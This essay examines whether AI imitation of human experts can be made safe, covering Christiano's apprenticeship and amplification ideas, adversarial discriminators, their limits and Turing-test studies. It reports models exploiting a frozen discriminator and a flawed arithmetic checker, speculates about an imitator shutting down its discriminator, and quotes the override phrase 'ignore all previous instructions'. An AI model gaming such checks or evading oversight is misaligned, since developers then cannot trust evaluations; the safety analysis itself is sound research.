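Paul Christiano's *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning*, published on Arbital, discusses systems that learn a task by copying an expert's demonstrations. He writes that the problem for these systems is to get the best performance at all, whereas for most approaches to controlling AI it is to keep the system behaving as intended while it becomes more capable. He prefers a conservative version, in which the AI must do at least as well as the expert according to every preference in some large class. This forces it to imitate closely. The AI could instead infer what the expert wanted and pursue that by its own methods,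 but Christiano isn't willing to trust such inferences about policies very different from the expert's. Under the conservative version, the AI can therefore do only tasks that a human can do in substantially the same way.

The promise that the AI will do at least as well as the expert covers only differences that the distinguisher can detect. Christiano notes that a distinguisher may easily tell a winning sequence of moves in a board game from a losing one but be unable to tell a good single move from a bad one. An AI that supplies only single moves could then play worse than the expert without failing the test. He suggests having both the expert and the AI explain each move, which gives the distinguisher more to compare.

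One possible repair is to make the definition one-sided, so that an AI passes if it is better than H at the task and otherwise indistinguishable from H. Somebody then has to decide which differences count as "better". This is easy for chess and for mathematics with checkable answers. For a business plan or a government budget, it requires a written standard for good results, which is the predicate φ that a human reference was supposed to make unnecessary. A one-sided test is also a weak check on side effects. A plan beyond human ability may have consequences that no human would have risked, and there is no human plan of the same quality to compare it with.

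In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano expects practical AI to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others, so real systems will probably not meet the definition. Developers could hide the strengths by adding deliberate mistakes, but this would make the AI less useful, and its weaknesses would still distinguish it from a human.

### Imitating a person with AI help

In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano agrees that an AI that copies an expert will never outperform the expert. He proposes that the AI instead imitate a person who has a collection of AI assistants trained in the same way. He thinks the result could far exceed human ability, though he calls it a big open question whether the approach can make full use of AI's capabilities.

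It works in stages, which one can write with the notation used so far:

1. M₀ imitates H working alone.
2. M₁ imitates H working with copies of M₀ as assistants.
3. M₂ imitates H working with copies of M₁, and so on.

Christiano adds that the stages needn't be separate. The expert could always use the current version of the AI, while training continues on whatever the expert does with it. In chess, the expert might want assistants that evaluate positions or pick out the key considerations. The expert would then demonstrate each of these tasks as well as the moves.

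Suppose that at every stage the imitator is within ε of the person it copies, and that the person calls on assistants ten times per task. Compare M₃ with an ideal that has the same number of levels but in which every assistant is H. H calls on ten assistants, each of whom calls on ten more, who each call on ten more, for a total of 1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 pieces of human work. By the hybrid argument, in which these are replaced one at a time, M₃ is within 1,111ε of the ideal. With ε = 10⁻⁴, that bound is about 0.11. One more level raises it to about 1.1, which guarantees nothing.

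The upper bound on the error thus grows exactly as fast as the amount of human work that the final system replaces. The real error may be much smaller, since a sensible person would catch some of an assistant's mistakes. The bound holds only if the tests at each stage have enough compute to run the rest of the tree and if their environments include the questions that H would ask an assistant.

Even with ε at zero, a person working with strong AI assistants is a less reassuring reference than an unaided person. Developers can observe such a person and collect samples, so the reference is at least real. But Cohen and Hutter's observation that no human has ever taken over the world is based on people without such assistants, so it is much weaker evidence about a person with a thousand capable helpers. Dai's worry about sudden power applies directly to that person.

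Christiano also concedes that in some domains the scheme reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning. If the expert evaluates a move by applying a mechanical rule to the assistants' evaluations of the next positions, the system works much like Q-learning, a standard method in which a program learns the value of each action from its estimates of what follows. The human is then "gratuitous", in his word, and makes the training data far more expensive. The system's ability comes from the rule, and the human's judgment and decency have almost no effect on the result. The scheme's safety argument no longer holds in these domains because it depends on the person's decisions shaping the outcome.

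### Organizations of human-level copies

Roko keeps each imitator at human level and gets the extra ability by using many of them. Under the weaker of the two definitions of friendly AI in *Turing-Test-Passing AI implies Aligned AI*, the AI produces the same distribution of outcomes as the current human system of government would have. Roko would achieve this by replacing people with accurate copies, starting with the most powerful, and he argues that any detectable change in the world would expose a copy as an AI. Even if this argument holds, outcomes would be no better than without the AI, though people would no longer have to do the work of governing.

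Roko's stronger definition takes a utility function U, a numerical score for how good an outcome is, and requires the AI to score as well as the best possible team of at most 10 billion humans with roughly Earth's present resources. He anticipates the complaint that even the best human team might not be very good, and replies that anyone who wants to stop AI is also limiting the future to human teams, probably worse ones. The possible teams include those behind everything people have achieved so far, so he considers the best of them vastly superhuman. Any result that a human team could achieve is also certain to be achievable, whereas many goals people might set for an AI may not be.

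The members of this ideal team don't have to exist, because Roko allows any human who could naturally have been born. This weakens the guarantee a great deal, since nobody can collect samples of behavior from a person who was never born, either to train the AI or to check it. A more modest version would hire the best living people and copy them. Their behavior could be sampled, but the copies would only be as good as the people available.

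The guarantee also covers each member separately, but the danger may lie in how they are organized. Decent people have staffed organizations that did terrible things, and organizations have held far more power than any individual, so the record that Cohen and Hutter rely on is less comforting here. Roko regards how to arrange human-like units as a political question that people have explored throughout history, separate from the technical problem of making accurate copies. History offers a lot of evidence about governments and companies, but their members were people who slept, quit, leaked documents and grew old. Copies that work without pause and have no lives outside the organization may not have these limits, even if each one answers every message exactly as its original would.

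His suggestion that the copies' decisions could take effect through a robotic military and police has a similar problem. Human soldiers sometimes refuse orders. That check remains if every soldier has an accurate imitator that can also refuse, but it disappears if the robots carry out whatever the imitated leaders decide. Somebody would also still have to choose U, which for a government is at least as hard as writing φ.

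## How does adversarial training pursue the definition, and what happens when it falls short?

The definition covers every distinguisher within a budget, and nobody can run them all, so adversarial training uses a single distinguisher that keeps learning. Developers train a neural network, the discriminator, to tell the imitator's output from the human's, while training the imitator to make the discriminator guess wrong. This method optimizes directly for indistinguishability, and Christiano had it in mind when he asked for a distinguisher as competent as the modeler.

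### Training against a discriminator

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* for data such as images of handwritten digits. They compare it to a contest between counterfeiters and police, in which progress on one side forces the other to improve. A generator network turns random noise into a sample. The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. When the method is applied to AI behavior, "real" means that the human produced the sample, so a high output means "human", the reverse of the labels used so far.

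Write p(x) for the probability that the human produces the transcript x, and q(x) for the probability that the imitator does. The training objective is

V = E_H[ln D(x)] + E_M[ln(1 − D(x))]

where E_H is the average over the human's transcripts and E_M the average over the imitator's. Training pushes D to raise V and the imitator to lower it. A discriminator that always outputs ½ gets 2 ln ½, or about −1.386. One that is always certain and always right gets 0.

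The best possible discriminator follows from a little calculus. A transcript x contributes p(x) ln D(x) + q(x) ln(1 − D(x)) to V, which is largest where the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) is zero. Solving for D gives

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

If the human produces a transcript three times as often as the imitator does, for example, the best output is 0.75. Putting D* back into the objective gives

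V = −ln 4 + 2 JS(p, q)

JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is built from the KL divergence. KL(p‖q) is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over samples from p, and it is infinite if p can produce something that q never does. JS compares p and q with their even mixture, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is 0 if the two distributions are the same and ln 2, about 0.693 nats, if they have no output in common. An imitator that lowers V against the best discriminator also lowers JS, so V reaches its minimum only when q equals p. The total variation distance ε bounds any distinguisher's advantage and satisfies ε²/2 ≤ JS ≤ ε ln 2, so a JS below 0.00005 guarantees that no distinguisher has an advantage above 0.01.

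Goodfellow and colleagues alternate between one training step for the discriminator and one for the generator, because training the discriminator to completion each time would take too much computation and would overfit on a finite dataset. They prove that the generator's distribution converges to the real one if the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and each update improves the distribution directly. The proof doesn't cover real training, which adjusts the generator's weights instead.

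*Generative Adversarial Nets* also describes two practical problems. Early in training, the generator is so poor that the discriminator rejects its samples with near certainty. The curve ln(1 − D) is then almost flat, so small improvements barely change it. The paper's fix is to have the generator maximize ln D instead, which has the same end point but a much steeper slope at the start. The second problem is that if the generator trains for too long without an update to the discriminator, it may collapse onto a few outputs that fool the current discriminator.

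If the discriminator does no better than chance, a developer assessing safety can't tell from that alone whether the imitator is good or the discriminator is weak. *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) notes that a suboptimal discriminator yields only a lower bound on the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The training signal can therefore understate the difference between the imitator and the human, but not overstate it.

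### Learned rewards as distinguishers

The same idea appeared ten years earlier in work on learning from demonstrations. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) starts with a list of measurable features, which for a car might be its speed and its distance from other cars. The method assumes that whatever the expert cares about is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights. It then repeats two steps:

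1. Find the weights that best separate the expert's demonstrations from those of every policy tried so far, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find a new policy that scores well under those weights.

Abbeel and Ng call the weighted sum a reward function, but they stress that it need not be the reward the expert pursues. On Arbital, Christiano calls it a classifier because it is meant to tell the expert from the learner. He says it has to be trained against all earlier policies, because if it responded only to the latest one, the learner could alternate between two bad policies forever.

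When the loop ends, no allowed weights separate the learner from the expert by much. If the learner's average features are within a distance δ of the expert's, its score is within δ of the expert's under any weight vector of length at most 1. Nobody needs to know which weights the expert has, but the guarantee only covers weighted sums of the chosen features. If speed is the only feature and the expert always drives at 50 km/h, a learner that is parked half the time and drives at 100 km/h the other half matches the expert's average perfectly. Adding the square of the speed as a feature would expose the difference, but somebody has to think of it.

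Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, drop the list of features and let the reward be any function of the situation and the action. They compare policies by occupancy measure, which records how often a policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. They show that without any restriction on the reward, the two-step approach would match the expert's occupancy measure exactly. With finite data this is a bad target, because the learner would have to avoid every situation missing from the expert's few recorded runs. They therefore add a penalty on the reward function, chosen so that the problem becomes Goodfellow and colleagues' game, with a neural network as the discriminator. The policy acts in a simulator, the discriminator learns to tell its actions from the expert's, and the policy then moves toward actions that the discriminator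 classifies as the expert's.

Ho and Ermon tested this on nine simulated control problems, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid body run. They mainly compared it with behavioral cloning, which predicts the expert's action in each situation. Cloning tends to fail when data is scarce, because a small error leads to an unfamiliar situation, where the next error is larger. On the humanoid, cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert at every dataset size. On one reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. However, the experts were policies that Ho and Ermon had trained by reinforcement learning, and they measured success by task score. Two runners can cover the same distance with very different gaits, so matching the expert's score is much weaker evidence of indistinguishability than a failed attempt to tell the two apart.

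The check also depends on the discriminator's input, which here is a single situation and action rather than a whole transcript. A discriminator given one word at a time would fail to detect the imitator from the spelling example, which picks "colour" or "color" with equal probability, unless the description of the situation included the earlier text. Discounting weakens the check further. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the 500th step counts less than 1% as much as the first.

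### What a discriminator of limited size can certify

In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) asked what we can conclude when a discriminator with p parameters can't tell a generator's output from real data. They consider a generator that has memorized m real samples and replays them at random. It copies a rich distribution poorly because it can never produce anything new.

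A fixed discriminator's average output on the m memorized samples estimates its average on the full distribution, much as a poll estimates an election result. The chance that the estimate is off by more than ε shrinks exponentially as mε² grows. The number of meaningfully different discriminators with p parameters grows exponentially in p (times a logarithm). So once m exceeds p/ε², up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, very likely no discriminator of that size is off by more than ε, and the replayed list passes against all of them. Showing the discriminator more real samples doesn't help, because it has too few parameters to make use of them.

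In Arora and colleagues' example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the list and the true distribution stays at ln 2, its maximum. So a class of discriminators can fail to tell two distributions apart even when they differ as much as possible by this measure. The same was true of the pseudorandom generator in the first section. Arora and colleagues add that if the human visual cortex is a network of moderate size, generated pictures can look realistic to people even though the generator hasn't learned the true distribution.

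This result has limited direct bearing on building a safe imitator. A list of things that a careful person really did is not dangerous in itself. The result also concerns generators that receive no input, and an imitator that answers questions would need a separate list for each question. For a discriminator with seven billion parameters and ε = 0.01, the list would need p/ε² = 7 × 10^13 samples, which nobody is going to compile. But the logic of the proof still applies, because passing the discriminator's test can rule out only differences that some network of that size can compute.

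Limiting the discriminator is useful anyway, because two sets of samples from one person will usually have no long transcript in common. A discriminator free to memorize could separate them perfectly, and the person would count as distinguishable from themselves. Arora and colleagues prove that a limited discriminator avoids this. With about p/ε² samples, again up to a logarithm, its performance on the samples is within ε of its performance on the full distributions. *On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) argues that the set of discriminators must be rich enough to detect differences but small enough for results on the sample to generalize. A larger discriminator makes the test stricter, but a guarantee that covers all discriminators of that size then takes proportionally more human data.

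Testing one discriminator after training it takes far less data. About 10,000 fresh transcripts from each side are enough to estimate its advantage to within about 0.01. This estimate applies only to that discriminator, but the definition covers all distinguishers.

### Language models against a discriminator

Adversarial training was hard to apply to text for years, partly because the generator chooses discrete words and the discriminator's gradient can't pass through that choice. Recent work gets around this by using the discriminator's output as a reward for reinforcement learning.

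In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, an OpenAI model whose text they could collect but whose internal probabilities they couldn't see. The method would work the same way with a person as the reference. They collected the teacher's answers to 200,000 user prompts and trained a discriminator, the same size as the student, to score the teacher's answers above the student's. The student's reward was the score the discriminator gave its answer.

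The 14-billion-parameter student trained to fool a discriminator reached 52.1 on a score assigned by GPT-4o, against 51.7 for the teacher and 50.6 for a student trained simply to predict the teacher's answers. Chi and colleagues describe the first student as comparable to its teacher, which is fair as a statement about quality, but the two are not indistinguishable. The student's answers to the main test prompts averaged 439 tokens (word pieces), while the teacher's averaged 329. On a second set of prompts, the averages were 263 and 149. Someone who only counted tokens could very likely tell the two apart much better than chance. The student trained by plain prediction was much closer to the teacher in length, at 319 and 151 tokens, even though its score was lower.

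Chi and colleagues also froze the discriminator to test whether it needed to keep learning alongside the student. After about 300 training steps, the student had learned to exploit the frozen discriminator and was writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. A fixed test is therefore a poor training target, even if it works well for evaluating the finished model.

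Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use human work as the standard. They combine the discriminator with an automatic check of correctness and multiply the two, so a wrong answer earns nothing and a correct one earns more the more human it looks. This is close to the one-sided definition from the previous section, in which an AI passes if it is better at the task and otherwise indistinguishable. They tried it on three tasks:

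- **Fixing bugs.** They used 22,000 human repairs of short Python programs. Accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the edits stayed about as small as people's. Training on correctness alone also made the model accurate, but it rewrote whole programs, although the prompt told it not to.
- **Writing stories.** The share of stories that an AI judge preferred to a human's rose from 2% to 22%. The stories were also more varied than those from a model trained only to please the judge.
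- **Arithmetic with a flawed checker.** Training on the checker alone taught the model to exploit the flaw. With the discriminator, true accuracy rose from 20% to 60% with very little exploitation, presumably because the people in the data hadn't cheated.

The arithmetic result is the most encouraging for safety, because the discriminator blocked a kind of misbehavior that the checker rewarded. In the bug-fixing experiment, however, when Damani and colleagues trained a model on the discriminator's reward alone, it learned to make small edits like a person's but didn't become more accurate. They point out that if correctness were easy to learn from the demonstrations, the discriminator would have served as a checker.

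A much better distinguisher than the trained discriminator was available in the bug-fixing experiment. If nearly all the human repairs pass their tests and only about half of the model's do, a program that runs the tests has an advantage of about 0.5. Running them takes little enough computation to fit well within any reasonable budget. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* counts it as a strength of adversarial training that a distinguisher can catch an imitator that fails at Sudoku, because a completed puzzle is easy to check. The trained discriminator apparently didn't learn to make that kind of check.

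Damani and colleagues also choose what the discriminator receives, because if given raw text, it can use any statistical difference, such as length or formatting, and push the model toward superficial matching. They pass each output through a feature map, which reduces stories to compressed descriptions and removes the model's written reasoning from bug fixes, since the human data contains only finished code. This is sensible, but it also means that the discriminator can't penalize the model for anything in its reasoning.

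Other projects apply the same approach to conversation. *GLARE* (2026) trains a model to continue long meetings, using a discriminator that ranks what people actually said next above the model's own attempts, without anyone having to label which attempts are better. *Limitation Learning* (2025) applies Ho and Ermon's method to film dialogue, then examines the learned reward for harmful replies that a model might have given if its training had gone differently. A reward learned from human dialogue, including film scripts, can favor such replies because the dialogue contains them.

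### The robot that prefers to fail

The discussion so far assumes that the imitator could in principle do what the human does. Christiano's *Against mimicry*, on Arbital, covers the case where it can't. A person shows a robot how to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds in 95% of trials, and the pile collapses in the other 5%. The robot needs 10 seconds to succeed, but it can knock over a pile just as the person does.

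Compare a robot that always fails with one that stacks slowly in 95% of trials and fails in the rest. Anyone who wants the blocks stacked would choose the slow one. Here is how the standard measures of similarity compare them with the human:

| Measure | Always fails | Succeeds slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of doing the same as the human in a given trial | 5% | 0.25% |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence (0 is best) | 0.593 nats | 0.658 nats |
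| KL divergence from robot to human (0 is best) | 3.0 nats | infinite |
| Total variation distance (0 is best) | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The KL divergence is infinite for the slow robot because the human never takes 10 seconds. The failing robot only does something that the human does 5% of the time, which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats. Total variation is the same for both robots, since a distinguisher guesses right 97.5% of the time against either. The Jensen-Shannon divergence differs between them because it depends on how sure the best discriminator is. A slow success must have come from the robot, while a collapsed pile is only about 95% likely to be the robot's, and training rewards the robot for the remaining doubt.

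Adversarial training would therefore push this robot toward failing every time. Christiano concludes that an imitator of this kind is no longer guaranteed to do only what the user would do, and that nobody should want this guarantee, because it would rule out slow stacking, which the user never does. How such a system behaves depends on how it approximates a goal it can't reach.

Michael Cohen answered the example in the discussion of his own proposal to imitate people at a computer. He attributes the robot's problem to too few samples or a bad approximation, and doesn't see why a good approximation of ideal prediction would go wrong. He thinks an imitator will learn whatever human behavior it is able to learn. He says the complaint that we really want the robot to get the blocks stacked is just a wish for safe general AI, and that if someone finds a safe option more capable than imitation,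 it will be better.

Cohen's preferred measure is the KL divergence in the other direction, from the human to the imitator. It is infinite for both robots, since neither ever stacks in 3 seconds. If both are given the same tiny probability of a fast success, the failing robot still scores better, by 0.05 × 3.0 = 0.15 nats, because probability placed on slow successes does nothing to reduce the divergence. So changing the measure doesn't fix the problem. Cohen has a stronger defense in the setting he chose, where the imitator outputs keystrokes and a computer can physically produce any keystroke. But the imitator may still be unable to work out which characters to type. If it can write the first page of a brilliant proof but not the second, it may do better on these measures by imitating the days when the mathematician got nowhere.

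A simple fix is to remove timing from the transcript. The slow robot then matches the human exactly, while the failing robot has a total variation distance of 0.95 from the human. This works for the block task, but ignoring timing would be dangerous for a robot that brakes a car, so somebody has to judge for each task which differences don't matter.

### A demonstration that the AI can copy

Christiano's own remedy leaves that judgment to the human who demonstrates the task. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also on Arbital, he describes a three-player game. Hugh is the human, Arthur is the AI that learns the task, and Eva is the AI discriminator.

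- Hugh always performs the task. Subject to that, he tries to make Eva think he is Arthur.
- Arthur tries to make Eva think he is Hugh. He needs no other information about the task.
- Eva reads both outputs and guesses which came from whom. She must be able to tell a success at the task from a failure.

In the block example, Eva first learns that fast successes come from Hugh and that most collapsed piles come from Arthur. Hugh then slows down to 10 seconds. Arthur can also succeed at that speed, so he gains by switching from failure to slow stacking. Play ends with both stacking slowly and Eva guessing at random.

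Christiano argues that Arthur can therefore learn whatever the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur can do. This is narrower than the set of tasks that both can do individually. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can cross a room, but their intersection can't move at all. More precisely, the intersection can't do a task exactly when Eva can learn to divide the ways of doing it into two sets, such that Hugh can't use any way in one set and Arthur can't use any way in the other.

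Walking and crawling fail this test because Eva can put walking in H and crawling in A. Stacking blocks passes because no division separates Hugh from Arthur. If Eva puts slow stacking in A, Hugh can still do it, and if she puts it in H, Arthur can.

Christiano gives a similar example from a video game in which a human player sometimes collects a star and the AI can't. The classifier may learn that whoever collects a star is human. An AI trained on that rule will chase stars it can't reach and score few points, even if it could match the human's score in other ways. Christiano advises the human to look at what the classifier has learned, stop collecting stars, and let the classifier retrain. The human can read off the weights if the classifier is a weighted sum of features, but it is much harder to see what a large neural network has learned. In that case, he suggests that Eva might have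 to explain her judgments or that Hugh might need AI assistants to help him act like Arthur.

Playing the full game for every decision would take too many resources, so Arthur would normally just act. Occasionally the system would pause before he acts, and Hugh, without seeing Arthur's choice, would propose an action that he thinks Eva will attribute to Arthur. Eva would then guess which is which. If she is right, she gains a point and Arthur loses one, and if she is wrong, the reverse happens. Arthur has to treat every decision as one that might be checked.

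The safety argument is that neither AI optimizes for results in the world. Arthur and Eva only try to do well at a guessing game, and the aims come from Hugh. Hugh is very unlikely to choose a catastrophic action, so if Arthur caused a catastrophe and Eva could recognize it, she would have strong evidence that the action was his. Cohen thought the scheme might combine the worst of both worlds, or at least do no better than imitation. He also worried at first that Arthur would have an incentive to shut Eva down, but withdrew this objection for current adversarial networks, whose generators have no model of the discriminator beyond the updates it causes.

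Another problem is that the game changes the reference human. The bound from earlier sections still holds, so Arthur's rate of any harm Eva can check is at most Hugh's rate plus ε, but Hugh is now avoiding behavior that Arthur can't imitate. Suppose Hugh normally glances around for children's fingers before he lowers a block, and Arthur has no camera to check for them. Eva will learn that whoever glances is Hugh, and the game pressures Hugh to stop. If he refuses, Arthur never learns the task, which is the right result. Whether he refuses depends on whether he notices that the habit is there for safety.

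### When the distinguisher always wins

The blocks example shows how one imitator falls short. Yudkowsky worried that every imitator might fall short, because an equally capable adversary could always detect the imitation. Christiano replied on Arbital that adversarial networks are extremely finicky to train, at least partly for this reason.

Checking is often easier than doing, as with Sudoku, so a judge with the same abilities as the imitator may detect flaws that the imitator can't avoid. Long transcripts make detection easier because small advantages add up. If a distinguisher has an advantage of 0.001 per response against a good imitator and 0.1 against a poor one, then over ten million independent responses it can identify the good imitator almost as surely as the poor one.

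The generator can lose its training signal when the discriminator gets too good. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) describes the case in which the best discriminator outputs exactly 1 on everything real and exactly 0 on everything generated, so a slightly better fake scores no higher than a worse one. *Training Generative Networks with general Optimal Transport distances* (2019) explains that when the real and generated distributions don't overlap, a well-trained discriminator gives the generator no gradient to learn from.

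People who train language models this way therefore try to keep the discriminator from becoming too accurate. When Chi and colleagues skipped the student's initial training on the teacher's answers, its score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, which they attribute to a discriminator that could easily tell the student's answers from the teacher's. Making the discriminator at least twice as large also lowered the scores slightly. *Ultra-Fast Language Generation via Discrete Diffusion Divergence Instruct* (2025) reports monitoring the discriminator's accuracy to confirm that it doesn't saturate. *TAD* (2026), which trains robot policies on a teacher's recorded movements, adds that an early lead for the discriminator should be judged against the student's starting point, since the student may not resemble the teacher at all yet. These are good ways to train a model, but they are also a reason not to treat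 the final discriminator's failure as evidence of safety, because the developers chose a discriminator that the model could keep up with.

Arora and colleagues prove that an imitator, or generator, with on the order of p²/ε² parameters, ignoring logarithms, can limit every discriminator with p parameters to an advantage of about ε. For a billion-parameter discriminator, this would take more than 10^18 parameters, though smaller generators may do well in practice. They also note that training may not find such a generator even though it exists. The proof assumes that the networks can produce any single output on demand, which the block-stacking robot can't do. Enlarging the rest of the network doesn't help an imitator that lacks an ability.

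If every imitator fails, one could still rank them by how many responses it takes to identify them. A distinguisher with an advantage of 0.1 per response needs roughly 100 responses, and one with an advantage of 0.001 needs about a million. Another option is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move the outputs of one distribution to turn them into those of the other. It remains meaningful when the distributions don't overlap. If a slow success counts as 1 unit away from a fast one and a collapsed pile as 5 units away, the slow robot is 0.95 units from the human and the failing robot 4.75, so this measure correctly ranks the slow robot as better. That ranking depends on somebody's decision to count a collapse as five times as bad as a delay.

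Ranking imitators by how much work it takes to detect them doesn't require deciding which differences from humans matter, so it can put them in the wrong order. A simulated person who is faithful except for typing two spaces after each full stop would be caught within a page, while one who types normally but has lost all concern for other people might go unnoticed for months if nothing in that time called for concern.

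## What does passing a Turing test, or any finite test, show?

In 1950, Alan Turing described a game in which a person does the job of a discriminator. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead them. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In most later versions, the interrogator talks to one person and one machine and has to pick out the person.

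Turing also predicted that by about the year 2000, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of picking correctly after five minutes. People often treat those figures as the pass mark, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that they come from a separate prediction, not the criterion. They would be a lax safety standard anyway, since a judge who is right 70% of the time has an advantage of 0.4.

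The Turing test has the same form as the definition of a safe imitator, with the interrogator as both the environment that chooses the inputs and the distinguisher that judges the result. But the test is much narrower, because it replaces every procedure within a computing budget with one fallible person, months or years of behavior with a few minutes, and the class of environments with whatever the interrogator thinks of asking. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) similarly criticizes the classical test for capturing "only a narrow slice" of how people normally converse.

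### The model that won too often

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports an experiment with 126 psychology students and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person played eight games, four as the interrogator and four as a human witness. The interrogator saw two chat windows side by side, one with a person and one with an AI, and had five minutes to decide which was the person. Messages were limited to 300 characters, and the AI's replies came after a delay that depended on their length. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

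Some AI witnesses received only basic instructions to convince the interrogator that they were human, plus useful facts such as recent news. Others were also told to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators could detect a machine at all.

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, over the real person in 185 of the 254 games in which it had the persona (73%). It won 74 of 107 games against students and 111 of 147 on Prolific.

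Interrogators chose the model as the human 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reasonably count this as a pass, because the interrogators couldn't reliably pick out the human. But indistinguishability requires a rate of 50%. A judge who reasoned as these interrogators did and then gave the opposite answer would have been right 73% of the time and wrong 27% of the time, for an advantage of 0.46. With 254 games, the margin of error on that advantage is roughly ±0.11, so luck doesn't explain it. The definition uses the absolute value of the difference between the two rates, so a model chosen as the human too often is distinguishable, just like one chosen too rarely.

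| AI witness | Chosen over the real person | Advantage of the judges, or of their reverse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 0.12 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 38% | 0.24 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | 0.28 |
| ELIZA | 23% | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | 0.58 |

By this measure, the persona made GPT-4.5 easier to tell from a person, with a score close to ELIZA's. Llama, a model from Meta, looks much closer to human with its persona, but partly because the result averages two groups of judges who leaned in opposite directions. Students chose it over the person 45% of the time, an advantage of 0.09, and Prolific workers chose it 65% of the time, an advantage of 0.29 in the other direction. Pooling such groups understates how well either could tell the model from a person.

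(These advantages are for telling which of two witnesses is the human. For a single conversation the figure may be smaller, but not by more than half. One can turn the pair "human, AI" into "AI, human" by replacing one witness at a time, with "AI, AI" in the middle, and by the hybrid argument one of those two steps must account for at least 0.23 of the 0.46.)

Jones and Bergen anticipate the objection that a model which beats people at seeming human has failed at being indistinguishable from them. They answer that people also differ in how human they seem, so one real person might well win more often than another, and an AI could be better at this than most people, just as it could be better at writing poetry or code. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well as the model if they had also been told to play an introverted 19-year-old. This is a good answer to Turing's question,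 but for the safety definition it amounts to changing the reference human from a random participant to someone playing a part. The advantage against that reference could be much smaller, though nobody seems to have measured it. The resulting bound would limit the model's harm to about the rate expected of a person playing a 19-year-old, which is an odd standard for a system that gives medical advice.

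The interrogators' questions matter as much as their judgment. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. The most accurate were the few who typed something bizarre, such as random letters, or who tried to override the model's instructions with phrases like "ignore all previous instructions". Jones and Bergen caution that these may have been the more skillful interrogators. Even with good judges, small talk gives no evidence about what a system would do with somebody's bank password.

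### Later tests and better judges

Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen ran a further 396 games on Prolific that always lasted fifteen minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, Llama 56% and ELIZA 17%. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human more often than the real person, which gave them a reversed advantage of about 0.19, much smaller than against GPT-4.5. Both the model and the game length had changed, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

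A Finnish experiment from May 2026 looks closer to true indistinguishability. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected ChatGPT 5.2 to do worse in Finnish, which has comparatively little training data and a big gap between its formal and colloquial forms. They let the model write its own role prompt and told it to match the length of the human's answers, which removed one easy clue. Of 36 judges, 17 picked correctly, 16 picked wrongly and 3 were undecided. Their score is the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of judges, which gives 0.03. Apart from the undecided judges, this score is the same as the advantage.

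But 36 games can't show that the advantage is small. The margin of error is about 0.33, so the data are compatible with a true advantage of 0.3 in either direction. Segersven and Henttonen decided in advance that the model would pass if the judges did not differ significantly from chance. Under this rule, fewer games make it easier to pass. With 36 games, the judges would have had to be right about two thirds of the time for the model to fail.

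The judges' reasons also suggest that someone could have done better. In 23 exchanges, a judge took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. Only 2 of those judgments were correct, while 15 were wrong and 6 undecided. The model had learned to write colloquially. A judge who assumed that the more colloquial answer came from the machine would have done very well on those exchanges. This pattern was picked out after the fact from a small sample, so it may not hold up, but an overall score of 0.03 can hide patterns like it. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen describe, the AI had the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training.

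In one study, people who only read transcripts told humans from AIs about as accurately as the interrogators who had held the conversations. Rathi, Bergen and Jones (2025), in *Judging the Judges*, had 50 people each read 50 transcripts from an earlier two-party game, in which an interrogator talks to one witness and says whether it is a human or an AI. The readers were right 60% of the time and the interrogators 64%, which is not a significant difference. The interrogators said "AI" for 60% of the AIs and 29% of the people, and the difference between those rates gives an advantage of 0.31. The readers' advantage was 0.26.

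The same experiment shows why accuracy is a poor stand-in for advantage. GPT-4o judged the transcripts correctly only 49% of the time, because almost two thirds of them came from AIs and it labeled most of them human. But it did better than guessing. It labeled 25% of the AIs and 8% of the people as AI, so its advantage was 0.17.

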